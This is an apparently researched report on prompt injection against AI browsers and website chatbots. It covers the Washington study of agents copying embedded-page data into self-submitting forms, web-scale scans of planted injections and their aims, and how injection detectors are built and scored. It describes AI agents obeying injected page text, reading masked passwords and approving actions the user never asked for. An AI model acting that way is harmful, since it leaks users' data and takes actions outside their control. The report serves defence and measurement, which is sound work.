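| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
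| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

A "yes" means that the agent took the action at least once. After a failure, the researchers tried at least three times in new chats. The table therefore shows which actions the agents could take and did not always refuse, but not how often an attack would work.

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could each read an embedded page from another site and type into a form. A successful injection could therefore make any of these agents copy data from one site into a form on another, defeating the same-origin policy. Edge's Copilot could read several tabs without asking but could not type into pages, so an injection could not send data out this way.

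Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their test page contained instructions for the agent to include the embedded page in its summary and enter the summary into a form that submitted itself. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing data from the page around it. The reverse version is the greater concern because an attacker could place it in an advertisement. The first version is more limited because many sites with private data no longer allow other sites to embed them, or don't recognise the user inside a frame.

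Chrome, Claude and Comet had the abilities an attack would need, but the researchers did not get an injection to work in any of them. Their simple attempts failed because the models refused to follow instructions in web content. They did not try sophisticated ones because their aim was to examine the browsers' design. Firefox's AI mode, by contrast, sent the model only the text of the outer page when the user clicked a summary button, so the model never received the embedded page and could not act on it.

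Some settings made attacks easier. The researchers let Atlas use their logged-in accounts and let Claude act without asking for approval at each step. Both agents could read a password that the browser displayed as dots.

All the vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined, and that Anthropic and the makers of Firefox had not responded. The university also disclosed that gifts from Microsoft paid for part of the research.

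OpenAI's objection is a reasonable point about how easily a real attacker could succeed, because the demonstration used a simplified injection. But it does not address the researchers' main criticism that, in these browsers, the separation between websites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend in the paper that people avoid AI browsers for now, but on the study's website they advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code on any page. Because these products change quickly, the table may not describe the versions people use in December 2026. Chrome's agent, for example, gained the ability to fill in forms during the study.

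In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports data thefts it demonstrated in several AI browsers. It doesn't name the browsers because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. The company recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (June 2026) presented a benchmark for violations of the policy. In the benchmark, a language model refines injected text meant to make an agent carry data from one site to another.

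An attacker can also take over a browser agent without injecting any text, and training the model to resist injections does not prevent this. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, which had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked. The extension did not check whether a click was genuine, so another browser extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

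### Altered answers and unwanted actions

Blocking every channel through which data could leave the system protects private data, but an attacker may instead want to change an answer or an account. An attacker can mislead a user with only untrusted content, as long as the user believes the assistant. The review that recommends a competitor to the shop's customers needs no private data and sends nothing out, and the planted job advertisement in the experiment by Pedro and colleagues worked the same way. An injection could also alter a summary of an email or a contract, and people who rely on a summary often haven't read the original.

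An attacker can cause an unwanted action only if the assistant reads untrusted content and has a tool that can perform the action. If the shop allowed its chatbot to cancel orders, a planted review might make it cancel the order of anyone who asked about the jacket. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce's standard agents would ask for confirmation before cancelling an order, resetting a password, finalising a reservation or updating a customer's contact details. Salesforce gave prompt injection as the reason and called the change proactive, without mentioning an attack.

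A confirmation prompt helps only if a person reads it before answering. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite older research showing that people often overlook warnings and pay less attention as the number of requests grows. In an AI browser, the agent may answer for the user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows that injected page text can make browser agents authorise access that the user's task did not specify.

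An AI browser can act on any site where its user is logged in. In principle, an injection on one page could make the agent buy something from an online shop or send a message from the user's email account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call this cross-origin action forgery and found that the same four products have the abilities it requires. In their harmless demonstration, an embedded page got Claude for Chrome to add two words to the page around it, but only after the user confirmed the action. Damianakis and Psounis cite more serious exploits that vendors have confirmed, including an account takeover in an AI browser and an attack that ran code through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant.

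False information can also affect an agent long after the user has closed the page. Several browsers in the Washington study combined information from different sites in their chat history. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawn from earlier conversations and pages. If one of those pages had been malicious, its false statement could have ended up on the list without any injected instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how a fake bank website might exploit this. The agent may recognise the site as fraudulent during the visit but later lose track of where the site's phone number came from, then offer that number when the user asks how to call the bank. They did not test this version of the attack, but when they asked Atlas to combine information from two labelled tabs, it sometimes answered with facts from other pages they had visited.

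## How common injection is and how much harm is recorded

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, either on their own test pages or in products whose makers they then warned. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how many people try. Two large searches of the public web, both published in April 2026, give a first idea of how many do. In August, OWASP compared its experts' ranking of risks with several thousand recorded incidents.

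### A search of 1.2 billion web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the archive that Kaya and colleagues had used to count chatbot plugins. That half contained 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts. A host is the part of a web address that names the server, so it usually corresponds to one website.

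The researchers collected phrases from known attacks, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and varied the wording to produce a list of 3,963. A program searched each page for all of them in a single pass and found 27,860 matches. They chose phrase matching because running a language model on every page would have cost too much.

More than half of the matches were not injections. Tutorials, news articles and code examples about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers had to separate pages that discuss an injection from pages that contain one. They grouped matches with the same wording and position, inspected representative pages in a browser, and read the unresolved cases one at a time. They accepted all matches in HTTP headers (the technical information a server sends ahead of a page) without inspection, because such phrases have no ordinary use there.

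This left 12,075 confirmed instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rate per page is

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000008,$$

or about eight pages in a million, which is one in 124,000. Counted by host, it is one in 87,000. An assistant that opened 100 random pages a day would need more than three years, on average, to come across one. The paper calls injection on web pages "widespread", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

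People visit popular sites more often than others, and the researchers found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains. Injections were concentrated among domains ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Job boards, web hosts and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular domains.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their keyword search finds only the wordings on its list, so it misses injections in other languages, in disguised text, in images, or in words that avoid the stock phrases, as the planted review in the web shop easily could. The count also excludes pages behind a login, which Common Crawl leaves out, and can miss injections that a site shows only to visitors that look like AI agents. The paper cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on disguised injections of the kind this search would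 miss.

The search missed an unknown share of injections, but even if it caught only one in a hundred, fewer than one page in a thousand would contain one. The study's larger limitation is that it covers only web pages. An attacker who wants a particular company's data would more likely send an email or fill in a form, as researchers did in EchoLeak and ForcedLeak.

To find a wider variety of injections, Khodayari and colleagues also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They searched only for servers that matched their phrases, so the added cases do not help estimate how common injection is.

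### Who plants the injections, and why

In the Common Crawl data, website operators put 81 percent of the injections on their own sites. Another 18 percent were in material that a platform publishes for others, such as job advertisements. Comments and other user posts contained 220 injections, or 1.8 percent. These are the closest to the malicious review in the web shop, and they appeared on 127 pages, about one page in nine million. But the archive consists mostly of static pages, so it may lack reviews that a script loads after the page opens.

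The researchers sorted all 15,387 instances by what each is meant to make a model do. Some have more than one aim, so the numbers in the table add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse personal details |
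| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a phrase that reveals an automated visitor |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, cite a page or favour a job candidate |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Many site owners use injections to keep bots away or expose them. In one job advertisement, the employer tells AI assistants to begin any application with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it, and asks human readers to ignore the rule. One musician asks AI systems to stream a song several billion times instead of training on it. These texts still count as prompt injections because the person whose assistant reads the page did not ask for the instructions.

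The paper classes disruption as an offensive aim and data protection as a defensive one, but the motive is often unclear from an injection's wording. The most common request in the collection is for random numbers. A site operator who puts that request on their own pages is probably trying to spoil the data that scrapers collect, and one of the paper's examples of data protection opens with the same request. Site operators placed four out of five injections themselves, so most of the collection seems to reflect a conflict between publishers and the companies that copy their pages. Khodayari and colleagues also see this conflict as the main setting for injections on the web.

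Attacks like the ones in earlier sections are rare. Of the 13 attempts to steal data, nine are requests for the system prompt. Another 157 instances, on 24 hosts, contain database or system commands meant to cause damage. The researchers judged that both kinds of attack mainly target customer-support assistants like the one the web shop runs. Self-promotion is more common, with 1,040 instances on 35 hosts that advertise content or products, and 48 that recommend a job candidate to automated screening software.

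The researchers grouped the texts into 363 templates, each covering sentences that differ only in details such as a topic or a number, and 54 of these templates cover 95 percent of instances. A handful of sites also have a large effect on the totals, since five of the ten most common templates appear on only one or two hosts each. But one template, a request for a fixed text to go on forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the combined collection. People may be copying a familiar phrase, or shared software may be adding it. Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

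Many of the injections are old. The researchers took Common Crawl pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and looked up earlier copies in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained an injection, as did 93 percent of those with a copy from three months earlier. These numbers can't show whether injections are becoming more common, because the sample leaves out pages whose owners removed an injection before October 2025.

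### How many are hidden from readers

About 70 percent of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as headers, code comments, and data meant for search engines. The rest are in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, a third of the injections in page elements were gone. Of the 2,939 that remained, 2,703 were hidden by techniques such as tiny type or text the same colour as the background. In total, nearly 88 percent of the collection is hidden.

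The 70 percent figure is more reliable than the total, because the test for hidden page elements was broad. It counted text whose contrast with the background falls below the minimum in accessibility guidelines, some of which is faint but still visible. It also counted text outside the visible part of the window, which a reader might reach by scrolling.

An injection hidden from readers may also never reach a model. Just over half of the instances are in HTTP headers. The scrapers that feed most website chatbots keep a page's visible text and discard the headers, so a header can influence a model only if the software passes on the server's complete response. The injections that site owners put in headers to deter AI crawlers may therefore have no effect.

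### How often models followed the injections

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether these texts work. They randomly picked 100 different injections, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

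| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Complete server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Across all runs, models followed the injection 81 times, or 1.6 percent. The three smallest models had the highest rate, following 8.0 percent of injections in plain text. These models have at most eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and some can run on a laptop. The other groups followed between 2.4 and 3.4 percent of injections in plain text. Two commercial models, one of them OpenAI's GPT-5.4, followed five injections in 800 runs across all four forms.

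The researchers attribute the difference between the forms to clues in HTML and snapshots that a sentence was hidden or out of place. Conversion to plain text removes these clues, so the injection looks like any other sentence. This matters for website chatbots because most of their scrapers convert pages to plain text.

Many runs failed because the page was too long for the model, and Khodayari and colleagues warn against interpreting those failures as resistance to injection. But the failures explain only a small part of the difference. Excluding them raises the success rate to about 1.4 percent for HTML and 0.3 percent for complete responses, still well below the 3.9 percent for plain text. Conversion to plain text normally discards headers and code comments, so some of the 100 injections probably never reached the model in that form. The success rate among those that did would be higher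 than 3.9 percent.

The commercial models flagged the injected text in 25 percent of runs and the small models in 5 percent. In six runs, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

Combining the two halves of the study gives an estimate of the risk from casual reading. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and a model that reads plain text follows 3.9 percent of them, random browsing would divert the model about once in three million pages. This estimate is crude because the trials gave every distinct wording equal weight, while a few wordings dominate the web. Most of these diversions would produce something like a string of random numbers rather than a theft.

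The trials measured how well models resist the texts people have left on web pages. Most of those texts are blunt commands not tailored to any particular system. A determined attacker can do much better, as Gray Swan's trained attack tool did in Anthropic's coding test. The summarising models also had no tools, so the trials don't show what an agent would have done next.

### Google's scan and the search for victims

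Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) used the same archive for a different purpose, to study what real attackers are trying to achieve. Analysts searched for stock phrases in monthly editions of Common Crawl, which each have two to three billion pages. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage as fitting the page's subject or out of place, and people reviewed the results. As in the other study, most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

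Google sorted what remained into five groups:

- pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone
- guidance, such as asking AI summaries to add useful context
- promotion of a business in AI answers
- attempts to deter AI agents, including one that lures them to a page of text that never finishes loading
- malicious instructions to steal data or delete files

Google found only a few attempts at theft, one of them by a site author running an experiment. The commands to delete files were simple and unlikely to work. The analysts saw no significant number of attacks using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted those methods at scale.

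Google's method partly explains that finding. A search for well-known injection phrases will mostly find people who copy them, and skilled attackers have good reason to avoid such phrases. Google acknowledges that its scan may miss uncommon wordings. The scan is good evidence that crude injections are mostly harmless, but much weaker evidence about how many sophisticated ones exist.

Google also reports that the malicious group grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The contents of the archive also change from one edition to the next. Khodayari and colleagues, whose data end in October 2025, take the increase as a sign that injections may have become more common since then. That is possible, but the figure covers only one of Google's groups over three months.

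In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published examples with a clearer criminal purpose. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page that contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for agents that can make payments, another that steered agents to a donation link, and a third that looked like a test of which AI systems would respond. Forcepoint argued that the use of the same templates on several domains suggests organised tools rather than isolated experiments. This inference is weak, because Khodayari and colleagues found the same few sentences repeated by site owners who appear to have only a dislike of scrapers in common. Help Net Security adds that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

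Scans of this kind find instructions but cannot show whether an assistant obeyed them, so evidence of victims has to come from incident records. Google's post does not report that anyone lost a file, and the account of Forcepoint's work does not mention a payment that went through.

### The OWASP ranking of August 2026

OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for applications built on language models. Until 2026, the ranking was based entirely on the judgement of security practitioners. For the edition published in early August, OWASP (2026) compared the practitioners' vote with a record of what had gone wrong.

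According to the security company ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders explained that one unusual year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

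Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but that it would not have ranked in the top ten based on incidents alone.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose each category gets a score $V$ from the vote and a score $I$ from the incidents, both between 0 and 1, and the total is

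$$S = 0.75V + 0.25I.$$

A category with the highest possible vote and no incidents scores 0.75. To overtake it, even a rival with the highest possible incident score needs a vote score above two-thirds. OWASP's actual calculation may be more complicated, but with these weights a clear favourite among the voters can stay in first place regardless of the incident record. The top rank is therefore evidence of what practitioners worry about, but hardly any evidence of how often attacks succeed.

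The vote and the incident data showed the opposite disagreement over misinformation, meaning false or misleading output that people or software rely on. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth place to seventh on the list. The two rankings matched for the disclosure of sensitive information, in second place, and largely matched for "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

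### Why so few incidents are on record

In a report quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to defenders' efforts: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti makes the stronger claim that low counts mean the defences are working.

A product can face a serious threat from injection and still have no recorded harm if it is well defended. Model makers train their models to resist injection, and success rates on fixed sets of attacks have fallen considerably. Microsoft and Salesforce fixed injection vulnerabilities in Copilot and Agentforce after researchers reported them, apparently before criminals had used them.

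But the explanation doesn't fit small websites well. Kaya and colleagues found thousands of sites whose chatbots accepted forged messages, and most of the affected plugins had no reported fix. If many people were attacking chatbots and only good defences were stopping them, these sites should be having regular incidents. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of private data, yet such leaks rank near the top of the incident record, although they often happen by accident. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, the low count would have to be due to the software around the models rather than to better models.

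The explanation is also difficult to disprove, because many incidents would show that the threat is serious, and by OWASP's reasoning few incidents show that defenders are holding back a serious threat. A count of blocked attempts would help test it, but vulnerability databases don't include one because they list flaws in products. A flaw normally gets one entry however many people exploit it, and it can get one even if nobody does, as with EchoLeak.

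Underreporting could keep the count of recorded incidents low even if defenses are weak. A badly configured chatbot on one shop's site would not normally get an entry in a vulnerability database. The owner may never learn of an attack, since few chatbot plugins show which passages the chatbot retrieved. A customer whom a planted review steers to a competitor has no reason to complain. By contrast, someone eventually notices a wrong answer, which may partly explain why misinformation appears so often in the record.

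Prompt injection incidents may also be filed under other categories, because injection is a method of attack, while several other entries on OWASP's list describe results. If an injected instruction makes an assistant reveal customer records, a classifier could reasonably file the case under disclosure of sensitive information. If a visitor gets a shop's chatbot to provide free computing, the case could be filed under "unbounded consumption", OWASP's name for uncontrolled use of a model. That category rose from tenth place to sixth. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, the guidance emphasizes how much the risks overlap. The project also left 1,075 incidents, about 14 percent of the total, unsorted. Some of these may have been injections, but there is no way to tell how many.

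Another possibility is that the voters overstate the threat. They are security practitioners whose work focuses on attackers, so they may give too little weight to failures that involve no attacker. Several of the project's sponsors sell protection for AI systems (OWASP, 2026), though nothing suggests that they influenced the vote.

Whether the ranking is an overstatement depends on what it is supposed to measure. The expected harm from injection is roughly

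$$N \times p \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of times models read an injection, $p$ is the chance that the model follows it, and $D$ is the average damage when it does. On public web pages, $N$ appears to be small and consists mostly of pranks and protests. For crude texts $p$ is a few percent at most, but it can be far higher for a skilled attacker. $D$ depends on what the assistant can reach, and none of these studies measures it. A chatbot that can only talk about jackets might embarrass its owner, while an agent with access to a company's email could expose everything in it. Practitioners who vote with that second case in mind can rank injection first without believing that it happens often. As a description of the harm recorded so far, however, first place is too high.

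A shortage of serious attackers best fits the evidence from the web. It would explain why so many poorly protected chatbots have caused so few recorded incidents, and why two searches of a vast archive found jokes, advertisements and complaints about scraping but hardly any theft. The main limitation is that both searches covered places where a careful criminal is least likely to leave evidence. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injection on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat", though it is common and persistent enough to deserve attention.

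Google offers an economic explanation for the shortage. Injection used to be unfamiliar and difficult, and even a successful injection often could not make an assistant carry out a harmful action reliably, so criminals had little reason to choose it over other methods. Google expects that to change because assistants can now do more for their users and attackers can use agents to automate the work. The 32 percent increase is weak evidence for this forecast. The economic argument is stronger, because an assistant that can make payments is a more valuable target than one that only summarises pages.

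## How injection detectors work and how they are scored

A business that rents its model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can't retrain the model to resist injections, but it can run a separate detector, a program that labels each text as an injection or as harmless. Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and the application then blocks the text, logs it or lets it through. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) calls detectors "plug-and-play" because they work with existing models without changing them.

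### Where a detector can go

The simplest place to put a detector in the web shop is in front of the model, where it checks each visitor's message. It can stop a direct injection before the shop pays for the model's answer, but it misses the planted review, which enters the context later through retrieval.

The shop has to check fetched content to catch the review. It can check each page once, when the scraper stores it, or each fragment when the chatbot retrieves it. Checking at storage takes less computation and shows the owner which review is suspicious, but it doesn't cover material that arrives during a conversation, such as search results. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies detectors that read every tool result before it enters an agent's context. A false alarm can deprive the agent of information it needs, so Liu counts a whole task as blocked if the detector flags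 even one harmless result.

A detector can also examine what the model produces. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a second language model to compare each new step an agent takes with the user's request, in light of the earlier steps, and flags any that seems to serve another purpose. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested it on the names and inputs of tool calls without the results, so it never read the injected text. In the shop, such a monitor might notice an order lookup that a question about a jacket doesn't explain. It would miss a reply that recommends a competitor, because the model can write one without calling a tool. Abbasi and colleagues ran the check on finished sessions. To prevent a harmful action, a site would have to run it before each tool call, which adds a delay.

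Some detectors read the model's internal activity, such as how much attention it pays to each part of the context. Only someone who runs the model can observe that activity, so a site that rents its model cannot use these detectors. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences, of which three describe detectors of this kind and eleven describe filters that work on text.

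The model's provider can also run a text detector on all its customers' traffic. This protects sites whose owners have never heard of prompt injection, but Jacob and colleagues consider it the harder job. The detector must also scan ordinary conversations with general-purpose chatbots. People have little reason to attack themselves, so these conversations contain almost no injections, and nearly every alarm there would be false.

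### What detectors compute

The simplest detectors use keyword rules, flagging any text that matches a pattern on a list. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, wrote rules for four signs of an attack: attempts to override instructions, requests for the system prompt, role-play and disguised text. On the ordinary test texts in their benchmark, the rules raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5 percent of attacks.

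Classifiers based on word counts learn from labelled examples instead of a fixed list. Shire and Kim's version counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It uses a weighting called TF-IDF, which reduces the influence of words that occur everywhere. In its simplest form, a term that appears $n$ times in a text, and in $d$ of the $N$ training texts, gets the value

$$x = n \log\frac{N}{d}.$$

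A method called logistic regression then combines the values of all the terms into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}.$$

Training sets the constant $b$ and a weight $w_i$ for each term. Terms more typical of attacks tend to get positive weights. The classifier is fast and easy to inspect, but it ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs.

Most ready-made detectors are fine-tuned language encoders. An encoder is a fairly small language model that reads a text in both directions and turns it into a list of numbers that reflects how each word is used. Developers start with an encoder such as Microsoft's DeBERTa, which has already been trained on a large amount of general text, and train it further on attacks and harmless texts. The output is again a score. Many encoders read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to truncate longer texts or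 split them into overlapping windows.

Shire and Kim's scores imply that their DeBERTa detector caught about 99 percent of attacks in the ordinary test and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless texts. The word-count classifier caught about 98 percent of attacks and flagged 5.1 percent of harmless texts. This test favours both detectors because the training texts came from the same sources as the test texts.

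A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, March 2026) describes such a system at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The judge receives the whole conversation, with instructions to ignore any fictional or academic framing and identify the underlying request. It assigns the request a category and a level of harm, then critiques this draft verdict. Finally, it gives a verdict with high, medium or low confidence, and the application converts the verdict and confidence into one of six scores from 0 to 1.

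The researchers tested the judge on 770 harmless messages from real users of Singapore's public-service chatbots, including some chosen because they resembled attacks, and on 159 attacks generated by an automated tool. The counts in the table are derived from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Detector | Seconds per message | Attacks caught, of 159 | Harmless messages flagged, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
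| Prompt Guard (encoder) | 0.04 | 25 | 37 |
| ProtectAI (encoder) | 0.04 | 63 | 133 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (language model trained for safety checks) | 0.53 | 117 | 15 |
| Judge using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 | 138 | 30 |
| Judge using GPT-5 mini | 2.67 | 132 | 15 |
| Judge using GPT-5.1 | 4.04 | 125 | 3 |

GovTech uses the Gemini version on its live chatbots because it is reasonably fast. The judges clearly did better than the encoders, but the test covered jailbreaks as well as injections. Most of the judge's categories concern harmful content or attempts to escape a chatbot's rules, and a review that quietly steers customers to a competitor doesn't fit these categories well. The judge also reads the attacker's words, so an injection might mislead it too.

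The paper's comparison with Amazon's commercial filter is not credible. The published figures imply that the filter flagged 767 of the 770 harmless messages and only 59 of the attacks, which is much worse than guessing. The test setup is more likely to be at fault than the filter.

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The detector takes a suspicious text $x$ and a clean version $x'$, computes their embeddings $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, and measures the change:

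$$\text{Drift}(x,x') = 1-\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x')}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x')\|}.$$

The result is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers tested four encoders on 51,603 pairs of texts, half of which had an injection in one text. The detector caught between 82 and 95 percent of the injections, depending on the encoder, and the paper reports false alarm rates between 1.7 and 5.5 percent. The paper's accuracy and precision figures imply different rates, from 0.3 to 4.1 percent, so none of these false alarm rates is reliable.

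A more basic obstacle for a website is that the method needs a clean version of every text, and a stranger's review doesn't come with one. The threshold is also set to flag about half of all pairs. That suits a test in which half the pairs contain an attack, but a shop would not want half of its reviews flagged.

### The classifiers of Shaheer and colleagues

Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, also used equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. They proposed putting a classifier in front of the model to protect web applications that have a fixed system prompt.

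Their attacks came from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition in which contestants tried to make a model produce a set phrase. The researchers replaced the most recognisable word in that phrase with random letters and digits so that the classifiers couldn't just search for it. After removing duplicates and entries they considered unsuitable, they labelled everything left as an attack, whether or not it had worked. The harmless texts were single sentences from the Wikipedia passages in SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The researchers trained the classifiers on 80 percent of the combined data and tested them on the rest.

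The study compared four classifiers. An LSTM is a neural network that reads words in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. A feedforward network is a simpler neural network without this memory. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, in this case 100. Naive Bayes treats each word as a separate piece of evidence.

| Classifier | Test texts | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
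|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 40,086 | 102 | 28 |
| Random forest | 40,086 | 72 | 115 |
| Naive Bayes | 40,086 | 201 | 100 |
| Feedforward network | 36,494 | 1,460 | 1,250 |

The paper names random forest as the best classifier, although the LSTM made 130 errors and random forest made 187. Random forest missed fewer attacks, which could justify the choice on a site where a missed attack would do serious harm, but the paper doesn't make this argument. It also reports an accuracy of 0.77 for the feedforward network, while the other figures in the table imply about 0.93. The researchers noticed the conflict but didn't resolve it.

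The choice of harmless texts is a bigger problem than either inconsistency. They were statements from Wikipedia and included no ordinary user requests. The attacks, which were competition entries, were mostly commands, with distinctive words such as "please", "translate" and "respond". A classifier can therefore separate the two sets almost perfectly by learning to tell commands from statements, without learning anything about attacks. A harmless customer message such as "please tell me whether the blue jacket is waterproof" looks more like the attacks than like a sentence from Wikipedia.

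Shaheer and colleagues acknowledge that they had single-purpose applications in mind, not chatbots. If an application only summarises articles, a command in the input is suspicious. But they propose permanently banning users if most of their messages are instructions rather than data. A shop that applied this rule to its support chatbot could ban ordinary customers.

The attacks are also unrepresentative. They all came from one competition, and the researchers estimate that they cover only eight types, one for each level of the game. Le and colleagues warn that such contests reward solving puzzles, so a detector may learn to recognise the style of the game but miss a realistic attempt to steal data.

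### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

Even if the LSTM performed as well on real messages as on the test, most of its alarms would probably be false. Two rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate $t$ is the share of real injections that it flags, and the false positive rate $f$ is the share of harmless texts that it flags by mistake. For the LSTM,

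$$t = \frac{19{,}941}{20{,}043} \approx 99.5\%, \qquad f = \frac{28}{20{,}043} \approx 0.14\%.$$

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged texts that really are injections. Precision also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of all incoming texts that are injections. Among all texts, a share $\pi t$ are injections that the detector flags, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ are harmless texts that it flags. Therefore,

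$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

In the LSTM's test, $\pi$ was one half and precision was 99.9 percent. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, so the base rate is 0.01 percent. A detector with a true positive rate of 95 percent catches 95 of the attacks, and its false positive rate determines how many false alarms it raises.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
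|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

With the LSTM's rates, the shop would get about 1,400 false alarms and 99 or 100 real ones, a precision of about 7 percent.

The formula also shows that for half of all alarms to be real, $(1-\pi)f$ must equal $\pi t$. When attacks are rare, the false positive rate $f$ therefore has to be about as small as the base rate $\pi$. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, the detector can flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

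A detector with low precision can still be useful. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the shop blocks about 105 harmless messages for every attack it stops. Blocking is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true of an agent that can move money, but probably not of a chatbot that can only answer questions about jackets. The harm from a false alarm also varies. Leaving one review out of an answer does little harm, while refusing to answer a customer may lose a sale. Reviewing the roughly 10,000 alarms at one minute each would take an employee about 168 hours.

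Nobody has measured the base rate for a typical shop. Khodayari and colleagues found a known injection phrase on about one web page in 124,000, but the rate in visitors' messages may be quite different, and it could rise sharply during an attack. Attacks are usually far more common in test sets. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that monitor agents' behaviour. In test sets that mixed normal cases with attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the samples, and no evaluation varied the share.

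False alarms also accumulate when a detector splits a long text into windows and flags the whole text if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the false positive rate for a document of $N$ windows as

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

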